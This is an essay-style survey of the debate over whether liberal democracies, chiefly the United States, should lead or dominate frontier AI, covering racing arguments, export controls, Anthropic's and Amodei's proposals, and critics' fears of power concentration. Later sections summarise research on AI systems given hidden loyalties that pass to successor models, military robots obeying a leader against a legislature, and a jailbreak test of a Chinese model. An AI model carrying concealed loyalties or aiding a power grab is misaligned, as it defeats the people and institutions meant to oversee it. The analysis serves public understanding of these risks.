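# Should a liberal democracy lead in frontier AI? The case for and against dominance by the United States and the United Kingdom

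## What it means to lead in AI, and how the question arose

Many American officials and the heads of several AI companies believe that democracies must build the most capable artificial intelligence before authoritarian states do. In practice, they mean the United States and its allies on one side and China on the other. They expect AI to become powerful enough to shift the military and economic balance between countries, and they fear what a dictatorship would do with it. Critics reply that a democracy could abuse that much power too, and that a race increases the risk of war and of humans losing control of AI.

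If powerful AI is coming and someone will have it first, should a democracy try to be first? Both assumptions are open to doubt. Powerful AI may take longer than the companies expect. Having it first may also matter less than it sounds if others have it a few months later, and much of the disagreement is about this second doubt.

The United States is currently ahead. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, puts the best American systems "at least several months ahead" of the best Chinese ones, but calls such estimates uncertain. It describes China as the only other country whose laboratories have the money and talent to pursue frontier AI. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, because it competes with those laboratories and wants Washington to restrict them. Its description excludes Britain and Russia by implication. Britain has strong researchers,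 and its government's AI Security Institute tests leading models, but its best-known laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. Russia is far behind and has no developer near the frontier.

### The technology and its terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In April 2026, Anthropic released one such model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected partners. It could find flaws in software and chain them together without human help. According to Anthropic, the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than they had fixed in all of 2025. An attacker would want the same ability, which is one reason governments care who has such a model first.

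Compute is the computing power that developers use to train models and run them for customers, and it comes from advanced chips. American firms design the best ones, and Washington tries to keep them from China through export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips and chipmaking equipment abroad. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as the American firm NVIDIA in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027.

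Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, so that a single system could do the job of an engineer, a mathematician or a novelist. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define AGI more strictly, as AI that matches the most competent humans in every field. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability. The best-known description of it is in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He imagined billions of automated scientists, each much smarter than the smartest human one, inventing new technologies day and night.

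The last term matters most. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote of a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a superiority in technology and other resources sufficient for complete world domination. Aschenbrenner illustrates decisive superiority with the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with a technological edge of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 3,000. But victory over Iraq gave the United States no control over the Soviet Union or China, so the war shows a decisive advantage over one enemy, which is far less than Bostrom described.

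The American monopoly on the atomic bomb after 1945 came closer, and people still argue over whether a ruthless government could have used it to rule the world. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* says that whether a technology gives such an advantage depends on the situation, since one that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may require much more than the ability to destroy, because the dominant power may also have to be safe from any attack by others.

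### Three aims, and racing

People who say that democracies must "win" at AI may be recommending any of three policies. The most modest is to avoid falling behind. A country with this aim wants AI about as good as its rival's, so that it can defend its networks and deter attack, and it accepts that the two will be roughly equal.

To hold a lead, a country must have more capable AI than its rival. Analysts usually measure the lead by how many months the rival would need to catch up. Anthropic wants the United States to have a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028, which would mean that China couldn't match that year's American models until 2029 or 2030.

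Dominance is a lead large enough to let a country set terms that others cannot refuse. A country can lead without being dominant. The United States is now ahead of China in AI, for example, but cannot dictate terms to Beijing.

Advocates switch between these aims, sometimes within a few pages. Aschenbrenner asks for a "healthy lead" that would give the democracies time to be careful, but also writes that a couple of years' lead on superintelligence "would mean complete dominance". Anthropic says its objective is a "safe, near-term lead", but elsewhere in the same paper it praises American companies and their allies for building the "tools for AI dominance".

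The slide matters because each aim needs its own argument. Fear of Chinese domination is a good reason not to fall behind, but it does not by itself justify a two-year lead, let alone dominance. Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligence would leave no stable middle position. If the first country to build it gains a decisive strategic advantage, the second will be in the winner's power, parity cannot last, and the three aims become one. The distinction between them therefore depends on whether a lead in AI would give a country that kind of power.

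Racing is a particular way of pursuing a lead. It means choosing policy mainly to reach powerful AI before a rival, at some cost in caution. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw out what follows in practice: a racing state avoids rules that would slow its own developers, and it tries to slow its competitor's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum trace the policy to four beliefs:

- AGI is technically feasible soon.
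- Controlling it while competitors do not gives a decisive strategic advantage.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
- Some other country is already racing, or probably will.

Anyone who holds all four will see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, the standard puzzle in game theory about two parties who cannot rely on each other. The two philosophers lay out this reasoning in order to reject it, and they think it ranks the outcomes wrongly. In that ranking, each country does best by racing alone, next best if neither races, worse if both race, and worst if it holds back while the other races. Each side therefore gains by racing whatever the other does, and both end up with a result they like less than mutual restraint.

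They also decline to call a contest a race unless it ends in a decisive strategic advantage, because they argue that a race needs a goal that someone can reach. GDP growth, for example, has no such goal. Anthropic similarly warns that the word "race" suggests a finish line where none exists, although it then describes the contest for leadership as "in large part a race for compute".

A country can seek a lead without racing, by guarding its chips and models while its own laboratories move carefully. Anthropic's proposals partly follow this approach. The company wants tighter export controls and action against distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Both measures would slow Chinese laboratories without requiring American ones to hurry, but they would not ensure that American laboratories used the extra time for caution.

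### Ahead in what?

Anthropic divides the competition in AI into four fronts. The first, and the one most people have in mind, is who has the most capable models, which Anthropic calls "intelligence". The second is domestic adoption, or how well a country puts AI to work in its businesses and public services. The third is global distribution, or whose chips, data centres and models the rest of the world's economy runs on. The fourth is political resilience, or a country's ability to stay stable and govern itself sensibly while AI disrupts its economy.

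A country can lead in one aspect of AI and trail in another. In the more pessimistic of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, Chinese models remain a few months behind American ones, yet China gains ground because it deploys them faster across its economy and armed forces and sells cheap, adequate systems to poorer countries. Analysts at JPMorganChase think the two governments are already pursuing different strategies, with the United States concentrating on the most advanced hardware and models and China putting more weight on rapid use at home, low-cost open-source models and exports. America's lead of "several months" therefore refers only to capability, not to which country is benefiting more from the technology.

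Anthropic ranks capability first because, it argues, better models drive both adoption and world market share. That may be right, but a company that sells frontier models could be expected to think so. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding goes further in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an essay for his ChinAI newsletter. He accuses the company of something like religious faith, with fixed beliefs and no willingness to consider contrary evidence. The list of fronts is useful whether or not one accepts the ranking. But Anthropic says oddly little about resilience, which it calls important, even though a democracy whose institutions gave way under the strain would lose what justified its lead.

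### How the idea spread

In Bostrom's usage, the holder of a decisive strategic advantage could be any state, company or AI system. He called a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top a "singleton", and said it could be a democracy or a tyranny.

The geopolitical version of the question reached a wide public on 1 September 2017, when the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, told students at the start of the school year that "whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world" (Meyer, 2017, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*). AIwire's *Putin* (2017), drawing on the Associated Press, reports that he also said it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly, a remark that has received much less attention.

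Putin's remark is weak evidence about AI, but it influenced how people talked about the technology. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, a 2018 article in the Texas National Security Review, opened with the remark and credited Putin with moving AI from the laboratory to the forefront of international politics.

In 2024 the idea became a policy programme. Aschenbrenner published his essays in June. In July Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in the Washington Post that the world had to choose between AI led by the United States and its allies and AI in the service of authoritarian power. He said there was "no third option" and cited Putin's line (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms*). Altman called for tighter security, far more data centres and power plants, a policy on AI exports and foreign investment, and new international norms.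 OpenAI needs data centres and power plants for its own business, so building more of them would also benefit the company.

In October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up quickly and keep key resources from its adversaries. It would use military superiority as a stick and offer supportive countries a share in AI's benefits as a carrot. Amodei asked only for a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one", but hoped that it might grow into an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the upper hand they had when the Cold War ended. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark replied that other people in the same circles privately call the strategy "hegemony". He had a point, since a permanent advantage is hard to distinguish from dominance.

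The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) gave the idea official form on 19 November 2024. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to advise it on the security implications of trade with China. The first of the report's ten key recommendations was a program dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI, which the Commission called "Manhattan Project-like" after the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Under the proposal, Congress would let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the secretary of defense would give the project's supplies national priority. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

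The Commission asked Congress to fund a race to AGI without settling where the race ended. It defined AGI as AI at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain, but then added that it would surpass the sharpest minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence. The same day, a freelance journalist objected in the Obsolete Newsletter that the proposal rested on "threadbare evidence". But the language lasted, and in 2025 the White House put "Winning the Race" into the title of its AI Action Plan.

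### Why the democracy has to be a liberal one

All these proposals assume that it matters what kind of state leads. A liberal democracy here means a state that chooses its government in free elections and limits the winner's power. Independent courts can rule against the government, individuals have rights that a majority may not remove at will, and the law restricts what the executive can do. Elections alone would not support the argument, because an elected leader who could ignore judges and legislators might use powerful AI much as a dictator would, and might use it to secure the next election.

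The advocates rely more on these limits than on national virtue. Aschenbrenner says he does not know what the right values are, and he trusts free societies because they experiment, compete and correct their errors. Amodei says such societies promise equality under the law and basic human rights but only partly keep that promise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that a moral case for an American victory could rest on the premise that a liberal democracy is substantially less likely than its rivals to misuse a decisive strategic advantage. The premise is plausible for a government whose courts and legislature still work, but it is weaker for people abroad, who cannot vote in American elections and whom those limits were never mainly meant to protect.

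## The case for a democratic lead

Advocates of a democratic lead seldom set out their argument in order, but nearly all of them rely on five claims and a conclusion:

1. Powerful AI is near.
2. It will give the country that has it large military and economic power.
3. The country that builds it first will shape how the world uses it.
4. An authoritarian government in that position would use it worse than a democracy would.
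5. If the democracies held back, their rivals would not.
6. So the democracies should lead.

### From powerful AI to a duty to lead

Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In early 2025 he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, to imagine 10 million new people, each with the ability of a Nobel laureate in every field. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that such a system was likely if scaling laws held for another year or two. Scaling laws describe how models improve predictably as developers add computing power and data. In 2024 Aschenbrenner had suggested 2027 as the date for AGI. Dubach later checked Aschenbrenner's forecasts in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics.

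The policy's value depends on when powerful AI arrives. Amodei conceded to ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years, but he called that span almost irrelevant because he expected the critical period to fall between 2026 and 2030. If powerful AI arrives in the 2040s instead, today's chip advantage may be gone before it matters much.

Amodei illustrates the power that AI would confer by imagining a virtual country of 100 million geniuses that assigns 10 million each to military strategy, making drones and weapons research. He suggests that a nation three years behind could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. He thinks it could even defeat nuclear deterrence, with sensors that find the quietest submarines and mouse-sized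 drones that sabotage missiles. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Amodei is less certain that such methods would work, but he considers the stakes too high to rely on nuclear weapons for protection.

These arguments rest on imagination and analogy, and the case for a democratic lead can be made without the most dramatic of them. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, compares AI to electricity in the podcast conversation *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025). A technology like electricity would make those who used it best richer and stronger, but would not let them dominate the world.

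Amodei argues that it matters who gets there first because each generation of AI can help to design the next, so the leader may pull further ahead until nobody can catch up. Anthropic adds that the political system in which developers build the best models will influence the rules for using them. Both arguments depend on the lead lasting, because a developer whose rivals match its model within months has little time to shape anything.

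The claim that an authoritarian leader would do worse is comparative, so American misconduct weakens it only by narrowing the difference between the two governments. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, and that it might behave responsibly abroad even with superintelligence, but he doesn't want to rely on that, given the history of dictatorships. Amodei's ranking of the actors who might use AI to seize or entrench power puts the Party first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies.

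Much of the case for a democratic lead depends on the claim that rivals would not stop if the democracies did, because otherwise everyone could slow down together. Amodei writes that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he sees no way to enforce a promise to stop. He told ChinaTalk that one law can bind all Western companies, but no authority stands above the United States and China. He guessed that treaties might make things 10 per cent safer, and thought that worth having.

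Aschenbrenner calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". Under the arms control of the 1980s, he argues, a superpower that secretly built more warheads gained little because each side already had thousands, whereas a country that cheated on an AI treaty could gain everything if a lead of a few months were decisive. But whether such a short lead would be decisive is disputed. If it is worth less, cheating is less tempting and a treaty is easier to keep. Amodei also conceded in the ChinaTalk interview that compelling evidence that AI threatened every country might persuade both governments to hold back, though he did not think anyone had such evidence yet.

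Even if all five claims are true, the conclusion follows only if seeking the lead is less dangerous than letting China have it. Amodei concedes part of this difficulty when he writes that building AI carefully is in "genuine tension" with staying ahead of authoritarian states.

### Four reasons to want the lead

Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Anthropic fears that powerful AI would remove this check. Amodei writes that armed drones could follow every citizen, and that a surveillance system could read a whole country's messages and list everyone who disagreed with the government, including people who had never said so openly. He also describes a personal AI assistant that could study its user for years and gradually shape all of his opinions. Aschenbrenner adds robotic soldiers and police that obey a single leader, which would end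 coups and popular uprisings. He writes that this kind of dictatorship could be permanent, unlike any in the past.

A democratic lead would not by itself prevent any of this inside China. The Party, which already uses AI to watch the Uyghurs, could repress its own people with models a year or two behind the American ones. Amodei thinks AI-enabled tyranny may be the default outcome there. He also warns that several rival powers could keep one another in check abroad while each crushed dissent at home, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A lead would help people in China only if the democracies denied the Party the chips it needed or gained enough leverage to demand restraint. The case for a lead is easier to make for people outside China, whom it might protect from conquest.

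Deterrence is part of the case for a lead. AI can help to shoot down drones and repair the flaws that hackers exploit, but Amodei argues that this works only if the defender's systems are about as good as the attacker's. Anthropic gives the example of its own Mythos Preview, saying that if a Chinese laboratory had built an equivalent first, Beijing could have used it to get further into American infrastructure.

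Strictly, this reasoning calls for parity rather than a lead. Amodei wants the democracies to "match and outclass" autocracies because he worries that an autocracy in the lead could move beyond reach once AI starts building AI. But a country that expects to fall permanently behind has a reason to strike early, and Aschenbrenner expects strong incentives to disable an enemy's data centres before the enemy's advantage becomes irreversible. He proposes offering the losing side a deal, but the offer would have to come before that side attacked.

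Advocates also hope to set the world's norms and standards, though their aims differ. The American government's interest is partly commercial. Its 2025 plan for AI, quoted in Asia Times, predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" and reap economic and military benefits. Kahl is more concerned with values. People increasingly see the world through digital services, and he fears that Chinese models would spread the Chinese Communist Party's censorship and propaganda. Amodei wants an international taboo under which governments might treat mass surveillance with powerful AI as a crime against humanity.

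Market share could determine technical standards, since customers tend to adopt whatever the dominant supplier uses. It would do much less to establish a taboo on surveillance, because governments, including the one in the lead, have to accept that limit themselves.

The last reason for a lead is that it would give time to make AI safe. Aschenbrenner thinks that having a lead of two years rather than two months could decide whether humans keep control. With only two months, the United States would rush through the most dangerous stage for fear of China, whereas with two years it could pause for six months, or move much of its computing power from making models more capable to making them controllable. Amodei similarly told ChinaTalk that the United States could spend six months of a two-year lead on safety and still finish ahead. He added that opponents of American AI laws were already warning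 that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down, and he thought they were right about that.

Anthropic also has evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with a common technique for getting round a model's safeguards, known as jailbreaking. The model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures are a reason to worry about a Chinese lead, but they are not evidence that a tight race caused the weak safeguards.

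### Dominance, or a lead with conditions

Two programmes draw on these reasons, and they differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests. One aims at national dominance. At the front of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump calls it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, notes that the administration treats this dominance as a foundation of national security. The aim extends beyond having the best models, as the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) also commits the country to leading the world in "creative and transformative application" of AI.

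President Trump's AI Action Plan calls for deregulation at home and sales abroad. It puts the Office of Management and Budget in charge of a government-wide search for regulations to revise or repeal, according to *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. PYMNTS reports in *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech* that the United States would offer complete American systems to allies that join "America's AI Alliance". MeriTalk lists the components as hardware, models, software, applications and standards.

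The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a similar case in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk and argued that big American AI companies should be free to build as fast as they could.

The other programme is a conditional lead, held by a coalition whose members would justify it by how they used it. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI and co-author of the 2026 book *The Bitter Struggle*, is one supporter. In GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*, he argues that the United States should build a lead over China so that it can then put safety first.

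Michael McFaul, a political scientist and former American ambassador to Russia, is more worried about economic overreach. In an excerpt from his book *Autocrats vs. Democrats*, he recommends a "Goldilocks solution" between fully containing China and fully cooperating with it. He would deny China the most sophisticated AI chips and stop American investment and research from strengthening its army, but keep most other trade. He estimates that a complete break would cost the American economy more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade. It would also leave Beijing with less to lose from invading Taiwan.

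McFaul concedes that chip controls have led China to invest more in its own chip industry. He wants democracies to expand their joint work on AI safety, and he wants some contact between American and Chinese researchers to continue. But he also wants "permissive conditions" for American AI companies, including those that publish open models, so that they can compete with Chinese companies worldwide. On that point he is closer to the White House than to Amodei.

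### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In the future Anthropic prefers, the United States closes the gaps in its chip controls and curbs distillation. American models have the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants, and it is still growing. Anthropic cites a study in which stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. In this scenario, the lead sustains itself because better AI attracts allies, allies bring customers and more influence over global rules, and the best scientists keep moving to where the most advanced work is done. Chinese AI companies can sell only to a narrow group of autocracies, and the United States can press China on AI safety and trade.

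In its pessimistic scenario, Chinese laboratories keep gaining access to American chips through smuggling, export licences and data centres in other countries. Chinese military hackers use AI to break into more infrastructure in the United States and most other countries. Huawei and Alibaba use older chips to build data centres across poorer countries. China can spare these chips because American chips meet part of its demand at home.

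When Anthropic announced the paper, it warned that Chinese companies might overtake American ones in this second future, but the scenario itself leaves them a few months behind, roughly where Anthropic puts them now. The danger in the scenario therefore comes mostly from faster adoption, hacking and cheap exports, which fits poorly with Anthropic's view that capability matters most.

The two scenarios also leave out many other outcomes. Washington could tighten its controls and China could catch up anyway, or the United States could win a two-year lead and waste it. Anthropic presents the outcome as depending on what American policymakers decide in 2026, which is unsurprising in a paper written to influence them.

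### How the entente is meant to work

Amodei has given the fullest account of what a democratic coalition would do with its advantage. Corr (2025), in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, quotes the main passage of the 2024 proposal, and Amodei supplied detailed terms in June 2026. Together they give this sequence:

1. The democracies secure the supply chain for AI. Members share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries.
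2. They scale up quickly and use AI to gain military superiority, which is the stick.
3. They offer the carrot. Countries that join receive chips, a faster spread of AI's economic benefits and help in a crisis of employment. Common rules for approving medicines would bring them AI-designed drugs sooner. They also gain a share in mutual defence, including AI-driven cyberdefences, drones and intelligence.
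4. In return, members coordinate their safety rules, reject AI-powered repression and place legal limits on their own use of AI against citizens.
5. The coalition starts with like-minded democracies and then admits less obvious partners that will meet its standards. As it grows, staying outside becomes more costly.
6. The isolated adversaries eventually find that they are better off accepting the same bargain and giving up the contest with the democracies.

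Amodei's model for the incentive to join the coalition was Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries. He would like the whole world to join eventually. If some regimes never do, he expects the coalition to be in the best position to "contain and outcompete" them.

The conditions for joining have changed since the first version. In 2024, countries were to support a strategy for promoting democracy. In 2026, Amodei promised that each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, but still required it to renounce using AI for repression. An undemocratic government might accept the later terms more readily, but it would still have to let outsiders judge how it watched and policed its own people. Amodei does not explain who would judge this or what would happen to a member that cheated.

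The hardest part of the plan is dealing with countries that refuse to join. Anders Corr, a political analyst who supports the plan, would offer China AI's civilian benefits if it ended its aggression towards Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. The democracies would then use AI to defeat Chinese censorship, so that Chinese citizens could educate themselves and bring about democratic reform. But if Party leaders foresaw the effort to defeat censorship, they would have good reason to refuse the offer.

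Aschenbrenner proposes a different bargain. Once it was clearly going to win, the United States would guarantee not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept common safety norms and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. Beijing could agree to this more easily, but only because it would leave the Party free to automate repression at home. The coalition cannot credibly promise non-interference while trying to end tyranny.

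Countries in the middle may also complain that the founders write the rules, which everyone else can only accept or reject. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* proposes giving the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems to a body broader than any single coalition, so that the people exposed to the danger help write the rules.

### Where the two programmes collide

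The White House and Anthropic disagree most clearly about regulation. The White House wrote, in a passage that Construction Dive quotes, that AI "is far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage," and it meant both state and federal rules. In 2025, Anthropic had backed laws in California and New York that require developers to disclose their safety procedures.

Amodei has since asked the government to go beyond disclosure and regulate frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Independent testers would examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of any model that failed. He welcomed an executive order from the Trump administration as a small step in this direction.

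This reflects a disagreement about what a lead is for. The Action Plan treats regulation as a burden that could make America lose its lead, while Amodei sees a lead as what gives a country time to regulate. A country two years ahead of China could delay six months for testing and still be ahead.

Anthropic said much less about rules for American laboratories in its paper on 2028, published a month before Amodei's proposal. Its only proposals there concerned chips, distillation and the promotion of American AI exports. Someone who read only that paper could mistake Anthropic's programme for a stricter version of the White House's.

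The division is less clear on chips, because the Action Plan also calls for stronger export controls against adversaries. The dispute is over whether selling chips to China can help the United States win. According to Amodei's interviewer on ChinaTalk, the American chipmaker Nvidia argues that the fewer chips it sells in China, the more customers Huawei will have. Others want the world, including China, to depend on American technology. Amodei compares selling chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. He argues that China will develop its own chips whatever America sells it, so sales only help it through the years that matter most. Dubach lists looser export controls as one way events have departed from the security response that Aschenbrenner expected.

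The two programmes agree about selling AI to allies. Anthropic praises the administration's efforts to export American AI, and Amodei's coalition depends on having AI to share. Sam Altman's position overlaps with both, as he supports export controls but puts more weight on spreading American AI to allies before an authoritarian government can reach them, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch*.

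### Who gains, and how the advocates reply

The clearest winners from the dominance programme are the companies that make and sell American AI, which would face fewer rules at home and get help selling abroad. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* describes federal loans, loan guarantees and risk insurance for the export packages that the government selects. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, so he too would profit from the freedom he recommends. The Next Web observes that Altman's phrase "commercial diplomacy" also fairly describes OpenAI's potential market.

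Some companies and investors would benefit from a conditional lead. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories it wants restricted. The Decoder reports that critics accuse it of stoking fear to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract. Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund for AGI alongside his essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. His forecasts advertise the fund, but he could also lose money if they are wrong.

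Amodei partly concedes the charge. He lists AI companies among the dangers, though he finds this "somewhat awkward" as the head of one. He says that ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be enough for them, and suggests that they publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or use their products for propaganda. He also notes that the California and New York laws exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The laws therefore apply to Anthropic but not to its smaller rivals, which is a fair reply to the suspicion that Anthropic wants rules to crush start-ups.

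The reply works better for some of Amodei's proposals than for others. Mandatory testing could delay Anthropic's own products, so the company is arguing against at least part of its interest, even if a large firm can bear the cost more easily than a small one. Chip controls on China do Anthropic little harm and handicap its competitors, so the case for them needs support from people with less to gain. Buchanan has some connection to Amodei, who thanks him for comments on a draft of *The Adolescence of Technology*. McFaul's support is better evidence, because he favors limits on the best chips out of an older concern with China's military power and wants to keep much of the trade that someone who simply wished to beat China would cut off.

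## The case that a dominant power would misuse or entrench its position

Amodei and Aschenbrenner fear that a dictator with powerful AI would no longer need people to carry out his orders. Some critics share that fear and also have it about Washington. They think concentrated power is dangerous whoever holds it, so a democracy that won the AI race would face the danger at home.

### Why rulers have needed other people

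A few soldiers are sometimes enough to overthrow a government. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) notes that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and that only ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. But such small groups succeed only if the rest of the army stands aside. In a mature democracy, a plotter can't count on some soldiers to join him or on the rest to let them proceed, because soldiers are loyal to its institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. More than 200 coups succeeded worldwide between 1950 and 2010, but successful coups have been rare in mature democracies.

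Officials can refuse orders as well. In 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal, and the attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than obey. The next official in line did dismiss the prosecutor, but the refusals showed the public what Nixon was doing and hurt him politically.

Davidson and his co-authors wrote their report for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Nobody has built these yet. The report describes three ways such systems could let a plotter act without human help.

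One risk is that governments and armies replace their staff with AI that is openly loyal to a single leader. This is more plausible than it sounds, because a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and has a respectable reason to want obedience. It is also hard to specify what the AI should do when a president and a court disagree about what the law allows.

AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve the army while working for someone else. The head of an AI company would be in the best position to arrange this. If AI systems did most of the company's research, that person could tell them to build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on until some version reached the armed forces. Davidson and colleagues say that this would be very difficult to do unnoticed today, because developers can only train models to deceive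 in basic ways that are easy to discover.

Finally, a few people with exclusive access to the strongest systems could use them to plan, persuade and hack, even if the army never deployed an autonomous weapon. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as now takes three years. If that happened, an outsider who saw each model four months late would see a far weaker one than the company's executives were using. But the estimate is one researcher's guess about a situation nobody has observed.

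### How a loyal army could fail a democracy

Military robots could be made openly loyal to a president. Suppose tension with a rival power is rising and the army is buying robots to replace soldiers. The president insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The manufacturer trains them to follow both the law and the president, but nobody settles which takes priority if they conflict, because the army wants the robots quickly.

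Later the legislature blocks the president's plans, and he orders the robots to surround it. His AI advisers supply a legal argument for the order. Human officers might dismiss the argument, but robots trained to follow the letter of the law might accept it. Any soldiers who wanted to resist would have to decide quickly, without knowing who would join them. Citizens could strike, but AI workers could keep the government running without them.

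Several things would have to go wrong for a leader to carry out a coup using military robots. Armies are cautious about weapons they might not control, and a legislature could require them to buy from several suppliers so that no one person commands enough machines for a coup. Designers could also train robots to refuse illegal orders, perhaps more reliably than frightened conscripts would. Davidson and colleagues recommend such measures and think these could make the risk very low if work starts now. They make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power.

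One safeguard against a coup now depends on thousands of people making up their own minds. The coup scenarios show that it could come to depend on a few design decisions made in advance, though they don't show that a coup is likely. Rivalry with China would give governments a reason to rush those decisions.

A leader could also weaken a democracy without robots. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully, and cheap AI labour would let a president do so, for example by auditing every critic's taxes. Davidson and colleagues add that a government funded by taxes on AI companies would depend less on its citizens, much as governments with large oil revenues do.

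### What winning would do to the winner

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) links this danger to the race itself. It argues that if superintelligence would overpower any foreign army, as the case for racing assumes, then the company, project leader or security agency controlling it would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of the United States. Democracy would then survive only if the few people in control were competent and well-meaning.

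Racing makes this worse, they argue, because the winner would have built the system quickly and in secret. Before it was deployed, somebody would have to decide which moral or constitutional principles should override its operators' orders. A developer trying to finish first would have little time to decide, and secrecy would keep most of the people affected from having a say.

An American president can order a nuclear strike on his own authority, yet no president has been able to use that power to rule by decree. The superintelligence that advocates of racing describe could be more useful for that purpose, because it could help a president arrest judges, read senators' messages and run ministries, which nuclear weapons cannot do.

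A better objection is that AI may not give any small group a decisive advantage, at home or abroad, if it spreads gradually through the economy as electricity did. But then a Chinese lead would be less frightening too. Advocates of racing who expect superintelligence to defeat every foreign army can't easily ignore how it would change the balance of power in Washington.

### Foreigners under a friendly power

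Even if American democracy survived, most of the people subject to American dominance would live outside the United States. The political philosopher Philip Pettit offers a way to explain what would be wrong with their position, even if Washington treated them well.

In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit argues, against a familiar view, that people can be unfree even when nobody interferes with them. His example is a slave whose kindly master never gives him an order. The slave does as he pleases, but only while the master stays in a good mood, so he has reason to flatter the master and avoid offending him. Pettit calls this domination. One party dominates another when it can interfere in the other's choices as it likes, without having to answer to the other's interests or opinions, even if it never does. For Pettit, freedom is the absence of domination, so a citizen can be free under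 a strong government if she and her fellow citizens can control and challenge what it does.

Foreigners rely largely on American goodwill, because they cannot vote in American elections and American courts protect them much less than they protect Americans. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, did not cover American agents' search of a non-resident foreigner's property abroad.

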